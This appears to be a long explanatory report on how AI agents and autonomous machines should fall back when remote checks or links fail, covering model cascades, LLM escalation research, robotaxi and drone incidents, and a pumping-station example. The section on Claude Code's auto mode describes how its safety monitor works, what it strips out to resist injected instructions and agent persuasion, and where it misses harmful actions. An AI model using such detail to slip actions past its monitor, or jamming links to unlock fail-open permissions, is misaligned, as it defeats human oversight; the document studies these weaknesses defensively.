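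*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which the first stage may give either verdict. This stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of Google's Gemini model. It decides queries that score far from its decision threshold and passes those in a band around the threshold to a language model. Widening the band reduces errors up to a point, then increases them. The measurements have wide error bars, but they suggest that a stronger model can overturn correct verdicts if it reviews too many clear cases.

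The width of the band needs particular care when the threshold is low, as it often is for safety. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a filter that blocks anything with a score above 0.15. With a margin of 0.05 on each side, the filter refers cases with scores from 0.10 to 0.20. With a margin of 0.15, it refers everything from 0 to 0.30, including the cases it rated safest. During an outage, an agent with the wider margin would have to hold all of these cases.

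### When low confidence is a poor reason to ask

Most cascades refer a case when the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is the best policy. The ideal rule refers a case if

(chance that the stronger model is right) − (chance that the local model is right) > cost of asking.

Suppose the local model has a 60% chance of being right, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and asking a stronger model carries a penalty of 0.1. Asking is clearly worthwhile if the stronger model has a 95% chance of being right, but it makes the result worse if that chance is only 55% on this type of case. The local model's confidence is 60% either way. Asking whenever confidence is low therefore works well if the stronger model is about equally reliable on everything, but it can fail if that model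 is a specialist.

Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this with a general image classifier backed by a larger model trained almost entirely on pictures of dogs. The confidence rule sent the larger model doubtful pictures of all kinds, including many that the larger model classified poorly. They then trained a small model to predict, from the first classifier's output, whether using the larger model would help. It learned to refer mainly pictures of dogs. It also did better than the confidence rule when some training labels were wrong and when the test pictures had a different mix of subjects from the training pictures. In one test, however, it fitted its training examples closely but did badly on new ones. A utility could collect the data for such a predictor by recording both models' answers while the link is up.

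#### Confident errors

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested two measures of a small language model's uncertainty in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. The first was how much the model's answers differed in meaning when it was asked the same question ten times. The second was the average probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. They scored each measure by how often a random wrong answer was rated more uncertain than a random right one, so 50% is no better than chance.

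On school math problems, disagreement scored 87%. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times shows no disagreement, so this measure can't detect its most consistent errors.

Word probability was less reliable. It scored 86% in a pilot with 15 arithmetic questions but 43% with 96 questions, slightly worse than chance. The 43% could be sampling noise, although related measurements pointed the same way. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that harder sums lead to longer workings, full of predictable connecting words that raise the average probability. An operator who saw only the pilot would have been falsely assured about the local model.

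On the same arithmetic questions, disagreement among the ten answers scored 83% and 87% in two runs, but counting digits and operations scored 84% and 83%. The disagreement had therefore shown only how hard the question looked. At the pumping station, the equivalent test is to compare how well the model's confidence and recent rainfall predict the model's errors. If rainfall predicts them equally well, the utility can use a rain gauge instead of the model's confidence.

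#### Unfamiliar inputs

A model's errors can change direction as well as increase when its inputs change. Besides the breast-tissue test, Moothedath and colleagues gave chest X-rays to a model trained on CT scans.

| | Familiar CT scans | Unfamiliar X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 35% |
| False alarms | 16% | 1% |
| Misses | 20% | 64% |

The model had produced false alarms and misses about equally often, but on X-rays nearly all its errors were misses. If it could classify a case as harmless without escalating it, it would clear most of the sick patients, and an operator who tracked only false alarms would think it had improved. A water utility could see the same pattern after replacing a gauge with a different type.

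#### Cases the stronger model gets wrong too

Asking a stronger model helps only if it is right where the local model is wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues' accuracy figures show how 250 mathematics questions divided between a small model and one about twelve times its size.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

Referring every question to the large model would correct 50 of the small model's answers and make 22 right ones wrong. The other 107 wrong answers would stay wrong, although a well-calibrated small model should be unsure about those questions too. Referring only the 56% of questions on which the small model's samples disagreed most gave 132 right answers, compared with 121 from the large model alone, because the small model kept some right answers that the large one would have got wrong. However,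 this arrangement sampled the small model ten times per question, which used more computing than sending everything to the large model. Five samples gave results almost as good and used slightly less computing than the large model alone.

The researchers also tried questions about obscure facts, 72% of which neither model could answer, so no referral rule could have helped much. An agent in this position needs more information, such as a reading from another gauge.

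Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) searched for the best cascades built from eight language models at many budgets. Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three or more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

Bouchard then simulated better confidence scores. A third model helped on four of five test sets when the scores reflected only whether the current model was right. The benefit disappeared when they also reflected difficulty that all the models shared, even though the scores were just as good at detecting the current model's errors. This is a reason to doubt that a medium-sized model between the pumping station and the control room would add much. The duty engineer may add more, because an engineer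 can look at a camera or phone the farmer instead of relying only on the data that misled the models.

### How language models decide when to ask

An agent built on a language model often decides for itself whether to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed experiments to separate a model's estimate of its accuracy from its willingness to act at a given accuracy. They tested eight models on records of real decisions, including whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

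Most prompts stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in that type of case. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. By comparing cases with different stated accuracies, the researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
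| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A value over 100% means that, according to the line fitted to its choices, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicts the threshold. A utility that upgraded from one Qwen model to the other would shift the threshold by 25 percentage points, even if it kept the same instructions.

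DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the stated accuracy and estimated the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the implied accuracy was higher than the real one. Average implied accuracy ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while their true accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied accuracy, yet was also among the models most prone to escalate. A model's escalation rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it can recognize its own errors.

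This measures confidence indirectly, and the models are much weaker than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026. But a small computer at a pumping station would run a model closer to the 9-billion-parameter Qwen than to the strongest one in a data centre.

The remedies also worked differently across models. The small Qwen model needed both the stated costs and time to reason. Reasoning alone didn't help, because the model predicted better but also escalated less. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone. It made the better choice in 65% of cases with neither, 76% with stated costs, 73% with more reasoning and 87% with both.

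Training on worked examples helped most. After training on three of the tasks, the Qwen model chose correctly in every test on a new one. But the 84% it scored without a stated accuracy overstates its ability to choose. The accuracy figures it made up were typically between 75% and 85%, and almost any estimate leads to the right choice when the penalty for an error is very small or very large. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as asking, so that the correct threshold was 75%, the model scored only 48% to 68%.

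An offline agent has nobody to supply the missing figure, but the utility can store it on board as a table of how often the local model has been right in dry weather, in heavy rain and when a gauge is missing.

Correcting the model's confidence scores against known results also helps. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that this improved the division of work between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one on every dataset it tested. But better scores don't guarantee a low error rate among the cases the local model keeps. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that referral rules alone don't check whether each stage's accepted errors stay within its share of the risk budget.

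*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) adds such a check to a chain that runs from a local model through a cloud model to a human expert. It uses statistical tests on known cases to choose thresholds that keep the chance of failure below a set level. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the known ones. Suppose the utility allows errors in 1% of the decisions the local model keeps, and its records show 6 errors in 200 such decisions, or 3%, during storms. The threshold is too loose for storms, even if the error rate for the whole year is 0.5%.

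### The two-stage check in Claude Code

The automated check that outperformed the 1,053 testers is a cascade. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and gives error rates from March 2026. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the user's project, go ahead without a check. Most others, including shell commands, go to a fast filter, where a language model instructed to "err on the side of blocking" gives a one-word verdict. If the filter flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final verdict. The filter can allow an action on its own, but blocking one requires both stages.

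The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. As a result, the model can't always determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or invented the name.

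| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some harmful actions that the filter had caught. It never receives the actions the filter missed, so adding it can't lower the miss rate.

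In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had authorised the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

The 17% miss rate comes from nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% is equally uncertain, with a range of about 2% to 17%. The ranges overlap, but the design ensures that the two stages together miss at least as much as the filter alone, so only the size of the difference is in doubt. The artificial thefts show the same pattern with more data. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

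The check's miss rate varies with the test. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the safety company Apollo Research had attacked the check with artificial cases. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. On the commands shown to the testers, the miss rate was 11%. A utility therefore can't expect its own local model to match a miss rate from someone else's test.

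### Losing the slower stage

Suppose an agent with a check like this loses the slower stage but keeps the fast filter, and blocks every action the filter flags. The March figures give the following results for 10,000 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones.

| Arrangement | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 40 | 17 |
| Fast filter alone | 850 | About 7 |
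| Block everything | 10,000 | 0 |
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 |

A cautious filter is therefore a usable fallback. It allows 9,150 harmless actions that would stop if everything were blocked. Compared with the full check, it stops about ten more harmful actions but blocks 810 more harmless ones, or about 78 additional false alarms for each additional harmful action stopped. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, that ratio would be about 780. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Blocking a coding agent from publishing a file may delay it a few minutes, but keeping a pump off during a storm may flood a street.

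A real offline filter would probably perform worse than these figures. Both of Anthropic's stages use the same large model in a data centre, and the fast one skips the reasoning. Offline, a pumping station would have only the model that fits on its own computer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-model cascade that screens chatbot conversations for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. The smaller model examines every exchange and costs about a third as much to run as the larger one. A flag sends the exchange to the larger model instead of triggering a refusal, so the designers could accept more false alarms and set the smaller model to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The smaller model accounts for about 77% of the total cost, which implies that roughly one exchange in ten reaches the larger one.

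The second model, used alone, flags only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If it became unavailable and the system refused everything the first model flagged, refusals could rise from about ten in 10,000 conversations to about 1,000, assuming the cost figure describes ordinary traffic. That increase is larger than in Claude Code. Designers who expect outages may therefore want two settings for the first model, a cautious one for when the second model is available and a less cautious one for actions that would otherwise wait too long. The less cautious setting will miss more, so the utility has to choose it in advance for each action.

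Other safeguards may also need a second setting. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if there is no user, it ends the process. An agent doing only harmless work would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, but after only about 235 at 8.5%. An outage could then shut down a well-behaved agent within one long task.

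At the pumping station, a cautious filter works well for a routine adjustment that can wait until the weather clears, but it is poorly suited to the relief gate. If it raised false alarms there at the same 8.5% rate, it would keep the gate shut in about one in twelve of the floods when the utility and the farmer had agreed it should open.

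## What the agent should do when no answer comes

A filter can keep blocking actions during an outage, but the water in the canal keeps rising and the car keeps moving. Designers therefore also need a fallback, which is what the agent does with the whole machine once it stops waiting for an answer. The right fallback depends on whether the agent can reach a harmless state from its current one without help. If it can do so just by stopping, a fail-safe design is enough. Otherwise the agent must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working despite the failure, until it reaches a harmless state.

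### Fail-safe or fail-operational

The same machine may need a different fallback an hour later because its situation has changed. A driverless car in its depot can switch off. If it is travelling at 40 km/h on an elevated road with no shoulder, and the next exit is 3 km ahead, its sensors, steering and brakes must keep working for another four and a half minutes to reach that exit. At the pumping station, the agent can leave the pumps off for days in dry weather, but if they are off during a storm, the town may flood within an hour.

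The longer a backup has to run, the more likely it is to fail, so a backup that is reliable enough for the car may not be reliable enough for the pumping station. If a backup computer fails on average once in 1,000 hours of running, the chance that it fails during the car's four and a half minutes is about one in 13,000. The chance that it fails during a twelve-hour storm at the station is about one in 84.

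An agent should also work out in advance where it could stop, because it may have only seconds once the link drops. A car can keep a stopping place selected at all times, much as the pilot of a single-engine plane keeps looking for fields to land in.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic lanes in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* cites a police statement that a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 cars. Some were on the city's elevated ring roads, which carry fast traffic.

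A passenger named Lu was on the Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped, with trucks passing on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he says his calls from the rear-seat screen kept cutting off. He got through on another number and waited nearly an hour for a specialist who didn't come. He then called the police, who escorted him off the road at about 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his trip took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. Another passenger waited an hour and a half for promised help before traffic police who were passing by rescued her.

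The car doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis, although police reported no injuries.

Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. It returned in early August, after about four months, in three districts. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, names them as the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. The stoppage also led Beijing to suspend new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide a few weeks later (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

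Baidu had still not disclosed a detailed cause or explained its fixes when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) covered the restart in September. Chinese press reports attribute the stoppage to lost contact with the cloud. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the loss triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. An automated message in Lu's car also cited a "network issue", but another passenger's screen showed a driving system malfunction, so the messages don't establish the cause.

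If the press account is right, the cars could probably still sense their surroundings, steer and brake when they stopped. Their designers had made stopping the fail-safe response, but stopping wasn't safe on those roads. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over, which would have required them to stay fail-operational for perhaps a few minutes.

Each stop was worse because so many cars stopped at once. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, a Korean newspaper article, reports an analysis in the Chinese press that a safe stop can be right for one car and still endanger traffic when dozens stop together. If a company has ten recovery crews that each need half an hour per car, the last of 100 cars waits five hours for rescue, even if the crews can get through the congestion. A fallback that relies on rescue therefore needs enough crews for the whole fleet,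 as the San Francisco blackout also showed.

American companies describe fallbacks that involve more driving. Interiano told Senator Markey that if nobody responded, an Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, "such as pulling safely off the freeway". Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars can drive on to find an appropriate place to pull over, and Zoox wrote that its cars can pull over without a connection. Nuro said only that a car would "automatically come to a safe state", which could include stopping in the lane. The companies were describing their designs, and none of the letters gives results from real outages.

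Some companies can also move a stopped car remotely. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, though nobody had used it outside training by February 2026. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Both tools need a working connection, so neither would help a car that had stopped because it lost its connection.

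### The Cruise crash

Pulling over would have helped in Wuhan, but in San Francisco in October 2023 it made a pedestrian's injuries much worse. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
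|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected, while the car was still moving |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone as far as 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the car stopped in response. Its software never recognised that a person was underneath.

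Cruise acknowledged that the car should have made an emergency stop, but pulled over because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. A camera on the left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, warned in the recall notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise stated in NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) that the car would have stayed where it was with the new software.

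Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified, despite public pressure to keep roads clear. The timings support this, since the car waited a twentieth of a second and staff were connected within about three seconds of its first stop. Staying still a little longer on a street with a 25 mph limit would have carried some risk of another collision, but far less than driving with a person under the wheels. Koopman also suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. The Wuhan stoppage could create the same pressure, and a rule that cars must always pull over would repeat Cruise's mistake.

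The cars in Wuhan had apparently lost the link but could still perceive the road. In San Francisco, the link worked, but the car was wrong about what was around and underneath it. The fallback should account for both lost links and errors in perception.

| | The agent can trust its own sensors | It has reason to doubt them |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | Carries on, and asks if necessary | Stays still and asks |
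| The link is down | Moves to a harmless state by itself | Stays still, warns people nearby and keeps calling |

The bottom right case is the hardest, because staying still may be dangerous and the agent can't tell whether moving would be worse. To use the table, the agent must also notice that its sensors may be wrong, which the Cruise software didn't do. Designers can make this easier by treating certain events, such as collisions, as grounds for doubt, whatever the software concludes about them. Waymo wrote to the senator that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without this confirmation" from its staff. That may be sensible after a scraped door, but after a collision with a person, the car should first find out where that person is.

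### Safe mode in spacecraft

Spacecraft designers have long had to plan for faults when help is far away, and they usually do so with a safe mode. When the onboard computer detects a serious fault, it turns off the instruments and other equipment it doesn't need, points the solar panels at the Sun and an antenna toward Earth, and waits for instructions. This fail-safe design works because a coasting spacecraft can usually keep coasting for weeks without harm.

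Orbit insertion is an exception. To enter orbit around a planet, a spacecraft typically has to slow down by firing its engine at the right moment. If the engine stops too soon, the craft may fly past. When NASA's Cassini probe reached Saturn in 2004, it needed a burn of about 96 minutes, and a radio signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth. A reply to a call for help would have taken at least 168 minutes, much longer than the burn itself. Engineers therefore programmed Cassini to continue through faults that would normally trigger safe mode, and to switch to its spare engine if the first one failed. Once Cassini was in orbit, safe mode became the better response again.

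Suspending safe mode has its own risk, because the fault may make the burn go wrong. Engineers accept this risk when stopping would almost certainly lose the mission. They also limit the suspension to a short, rehearsed sequence, which is much easier to test than a general permission to carry on.

Another way to reduce the danger is to choose an arrival that depends less on any one burn. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury, planned a series of 16 burns starting on 21 November 2026, according to ESA's *Training while flying*. It arrived more slowly than most planetary missions, using a technique called weak stability capture, which generally leaves more chances to recover from a missed burn. A problem ended one burn early. When contact returned after a planned gap, controllers found the craft in safe mode, but it was in orbit and the mission was safe, according to ESA's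 *Latest updates*. Similarly, a robotaxi company could keep its cars off roads where they have nowhere to stop, so that a simple fallback is safe more often.

BepiColombo also shows that an answer can take much longer than the signal's travel time. When the craft separated in September from the module that had carried it to Mercury, it was 200 million kilometres away, and a radio signal took about 11 minutes to cover that distance. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026) reports that controllers expected to wait nearly two hours for confirmation. A fallback timed only to the signal delay would have started far too early.

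### Lost-link procedures for drones

A drone that loses its control link can't wait indefinitely for an answer, because a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying until it lands and a hovering one drains its battery. Operators therefore program a lost-link procedure before take-off. A small drone typically climbs to a set height, flies back to its launch point and lands. A larger one may follow a planned route to a holding area, circle there for a set time in case the link returns, and then fly to a chosen landing site. It can also switch its transponder to code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers to the lost link.

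Much of the benefit of a fixed procedure is that it is predictable. Controllers who know the procedure can clear other aircraft out of the way even though nobody can command the drone. An AI agent that improvised a route might save time, but the people around it would not know what to expect. For the same reason, the pumping station's engineer should know at what level the agent will open the relief gate, even if the control room has heard nothing for an hour.

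The right procedure still depends on conditions at the time. Consider a drone 3 km from home that flies at 10 metres per second and has eight minutes of battery left. In calm air it needs five minutes to get home, so it can hover for about two minutes in case the link returns and keep a minute in reserve. Against a headwind of 5 metres per second, the trip would take ten minutes, so a drone with a fixed instruction to return home would run out of battery and come down on the way. It should look for a closer place to land instead.

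Mistakes in preparation can make the procedure dangerous too. If the operator sets the return height lower than a nearby crane, the drone may fly into it. The procedure can also fail to run. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link near Washington, and a software fault kept it from returning to base as planned. It entered the capital's restricted airspace before its operators regained control.

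### A degradation ladder

An agent can usually follow a degradation ladder, a series of steps that each give up more of its function than the one before, rather than go straight from normal work to its last resort.

1. Retry. The agent sends its request again and doubles the wait each time. With waits of one, two, four and eight seconds, it makes four more attempts in 15 seconds. A random variation in the waits prevents a whole fleet from calling at the same instant and overloading a service that has just recovered.
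2. Try another channel. A second channel helps only if it avoids the part that failed. Waymo has assistants at four sites and reassigns work if one site goes down, which protects against a power cut at one building but not against faulty software that all four use. A satellite link and a mobile link are no better than one if both lead to the same broken server.
3. Narrow the permitted actions. The agent sets aside everything that needs an answer and takes on no new work. A robotaxi can finish its current trip but shouldn't pick up another passenger.
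4. Slow down. This gives the agent more time to notice mistakes and makes many of them less harmful. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 9 metres from 30 km/h. On a fast road, though, a very slow car is a hazard itself.
5. Move to a harmless state. The agent should choose one where it can remain for the whole outage. A bus stop may do for two minutes but not for two hours.
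6. Stop. An agent that can't reach a better place stops where it is, warns the people around it and keeps calling for help. A robotaxi should also tell its passengers whether it is safer to stay inside.

The agent should follow these steps in order by default, but a car that has been in a collision should go straight to the last step, and a drone with little battery left should skip the early ones. An agent can also combine steps, for example by retrying while it drives to the roadside.

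Stopping comes last because an agent that has shut itself down can't improve its position. In Wuhan, the cars seem to have gone almost directly to this step, although it's unclear from the published accounts whether they tried to reconnect first.

### Timers and resuming

The agent needs one timer to decide when the link is lost and another to decide when it must act. For the first, the remote check can send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the agent treats the link as lost after missing several in a row. Suppose the check sends one every ten seconds and the link randomly drops 10% of them. An agent that reacts after three missed heartbeats will have about eight false alarms a day. Waiting for six reduces that to about one every four months, but the agent then takes a minute to notice a real loss instead of half a minute.

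In practice, a satellite link in heavy rain loses many messages in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent than this and come mostly in storms. The utility should set the number from records of bad weather. A heartbeat shows only that the link works, so the agent still needs a deadline for each question.

The second timer counts back from the harm:

latest start = time to harm − time needed to reach the harmless state − safety margin.

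If fog will make a car's sensors unreliable in ten minutes and the nearest lay-by is four minutes away, the car must set off within four minutes to keep a two-minute margin. It can use those four minutes for the first steps of the ladder. An agent that gave each step a fixed time instead of calculating this deadline could still be retrying when it should be moving.

The agent shouldn't resume normal operation as soon as the link returns, because an unsteady link could make a car pull out and pull over repeatedly. It can wait until the link has been steady for, say, five minutes, although it should use even a brief connection to report where it is and ask for urgent help. Instructions also need an expiry time, because an instruction to open the relief gate may have been right when the engineer sent it but wrong when it arrives an hour later.

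Like the risk budget, the agent's normal permissions should return only after a review. ArduPilot, open-source software that flies many drones, has a limited version of this rule. If the radio signal returns after a drone has started its lost-link procedure, the drone continues the procedure until the pilot selects another flight mode. A company should restart a fleet in small groups, because a hundred simultaneous requests for permission to move can create another backlog.

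### Simplex, a simple controller behind a complex one

The ladder is itself software, and it has to work when the agent's main model is confused. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, separates the two. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the work in normal conditions. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it will always behave safely. An AI agent's local model would take this place.
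- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify its behaviour thoroughly.
- A decision module monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal does something similar. The learner drives, and the instructor only has to know how to stop the car and when it will soon be too late to stop. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose new flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs that monitor a running system and switch to a trusted alternative when it approaches a limit.

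The decision module relies on a recoverable region, the set of all conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. The module lets the complex controller take an action only if every condition that could result before the next check is inside that region. If the module intervened only after the machine had left the region, the simple controller could no longer keep the machine safe.

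For the relief gate, suppose the canal rises by at most 2 cm a minute, the gate takes two minutes to open, and it must then be open for fifteen minutes to prevent an overflow. The simple controller must start opening the gate at least 17 minutes before the water would reach the top of the bank. If the decision module reads the gauges once a minute, it needs another minute, so it must act when the water is 18 × 2 = 36 cm below the top. Above that mark, the controller may not be able to open the gate early enough to keep the town dry.

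The local model is still useful. It can tune the pumps to keep the water below the mark, and it can warn the engineer early. But it can't delay opening the gate once the water reaches the mark, even if it correctly predicts that the rain is about to stop. The farmer will sometimes lose a crop that a perfect forecast would have saved, but the guarantee won't depend on the forecast.

Engineers who verify a controller can only guarantee that it is safe under the conditions they assumed. If the canal rises by 3 cm a minute, it covers the last 36 cm in 12 minutes, and the gate opens too late even though the software works correctly. A mark at 54 cm would allow for that faster rise but would put water on the field more often.

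A simple controller also can't correct false inputs. If both controllers read the same clogged gauge, both will be wrong. In the Cruise crash, even a flawless controller would have dragged the pedestrian if it had received the same wrong classification.

Simplex also does not help if the simple controller has no safe action available. For example, a controller that can only brake cannot protect a car on an elevated road with fast traffic behind it. If applied strictly, the recoverable region would exclude such a road, so the designers would have to keep the car off it or make the backup controller able to drive to an exit.

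The recoverable region is harder to define for an agent that works only in software. Engineers can calculate how fast the water in a canal rises, but they have no equation for when an email exchange with a customer becomes unrecoverable. A reasonable simple controller for such an agent is a read-only mode, which lets it look things up but change nothing. That is safe for a research assistant but not for an agent in charge of a hospital's oxygen orders.

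### The relief gate in a flood

Suppose that, at the pumping station, the utility and the farmer have agreed when the gate may open, and the utility has added a mobile link and a third water gauge. The water in the canal is 80 cm below the top of the bank and rising 2 cm a minute, so the canal will overflow in 40 minutes. The satellite link has just gone silent.

| Minute | Water below the top of the bank | What the agent does |
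|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 cm | Asks the control room for permission to open the gate, gets no reply and retries |
| 1 | 78 cm | Sends the same request over the mobile link |
| 3 | 74 cm | Puts off everything that isn't urgent, runs every healthy pump at full speed and sounds a siren at the field |
| 20 | 40 cm | Sends a last message stating that the gate will start to open in two minutes |
| 22 | 36 cm | Starts to open the gate, if at least two gauges confirm the level |
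| 24 | 32 cm | Has the gate fully open and keeps the pumps running |

Two steps of the general ladder don't fit here. Slowing the pumps would make the canal rise faster, so the agent skips that step. Stopping them would be the most harmful thing the agent could do in a flood. The harmless state for the town, though not for the farmer, is to have the gate open and the pumps running, so the station has to keep its power and motors working until the rain passes.

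If the engineer replies at minute 21 and refuses, the gate stays shut, because the agent's permission applied only while it had no contact. The case is harder if the engineer replies "give me ten minutes", because the agent still has no decision and the water will reach the mark in one minute. A late answer still counts as no answer, even if someone is on the line, so the agent opens the gate at the mark. Every request should therefore state the deadline.

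The gauges may also disagree. If the station had only two and required both to confirm the level, one broken gauge would keep the gate shut. If each gauge fails independently in 5% of storms, this would happen in nearly 10% of storms. With three gauges and a rule that any two are enough, it would happen in about 0.7%. The rule would fail if debris clogged all three, so at least one gauge should work differently, such as by radar from above the water.

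When the water falls, the agent can wait to close the gate until the level has stayed 60 cm below the top for half an hour. It shouldn't close the gate as soon as the level drops below the mark, because the canal could rise again and the gate would open and close all night. The extra wait does little harm, since the crop is already under water.

The gate may also jam. The agent can try the motor again, but if the gate still won't move, the agent can no longer reach a harmless state. It should then keep every pump running and sound the town's flood siren, which works over a cable from the station and needs no satellite link.

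## Permissions that survive an outage, and outages caused on purpose

The pumping station's agent may open the relief gate without an answer from the control room only while the two are out of contact. So someone who wanted the gate open, perhaps to protect a cellar in town, could try to jam the satellite signal. A design that handles accidental outages well can fail completely in a deliberate one.

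### What failing open and failing closed cost

Suppose a check is unreachable 1% of the time, and 100 of every million requests are harmful. If the failures are random, a check that fails open lets through about one harmful request per million, while a check that fails closed blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so failing open looks much better. But if the people who send the harmful requests can also block the check, failing open lets all 100 through, however reliable the check is for everyone else.

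If the agent fails closed, an attacker who blocks the approval check can't get a harmful action approved but can stop every action that needs approval. At the station, that could keep the relief gate shut during a flood. The utility should therefore decide, for each action, whether an attacker would do less damage by forcing it or by blocking it.

### Certificate revocation on the web

Web browser developers have struggled with this choice for years. A secure website presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. A certificate that was correct when issued can become wrong later, for example because a thief copies the key. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) describes a wave of certificates being replaced as a precaution after a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.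 An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, but the browser then has to find out that it was revoked.

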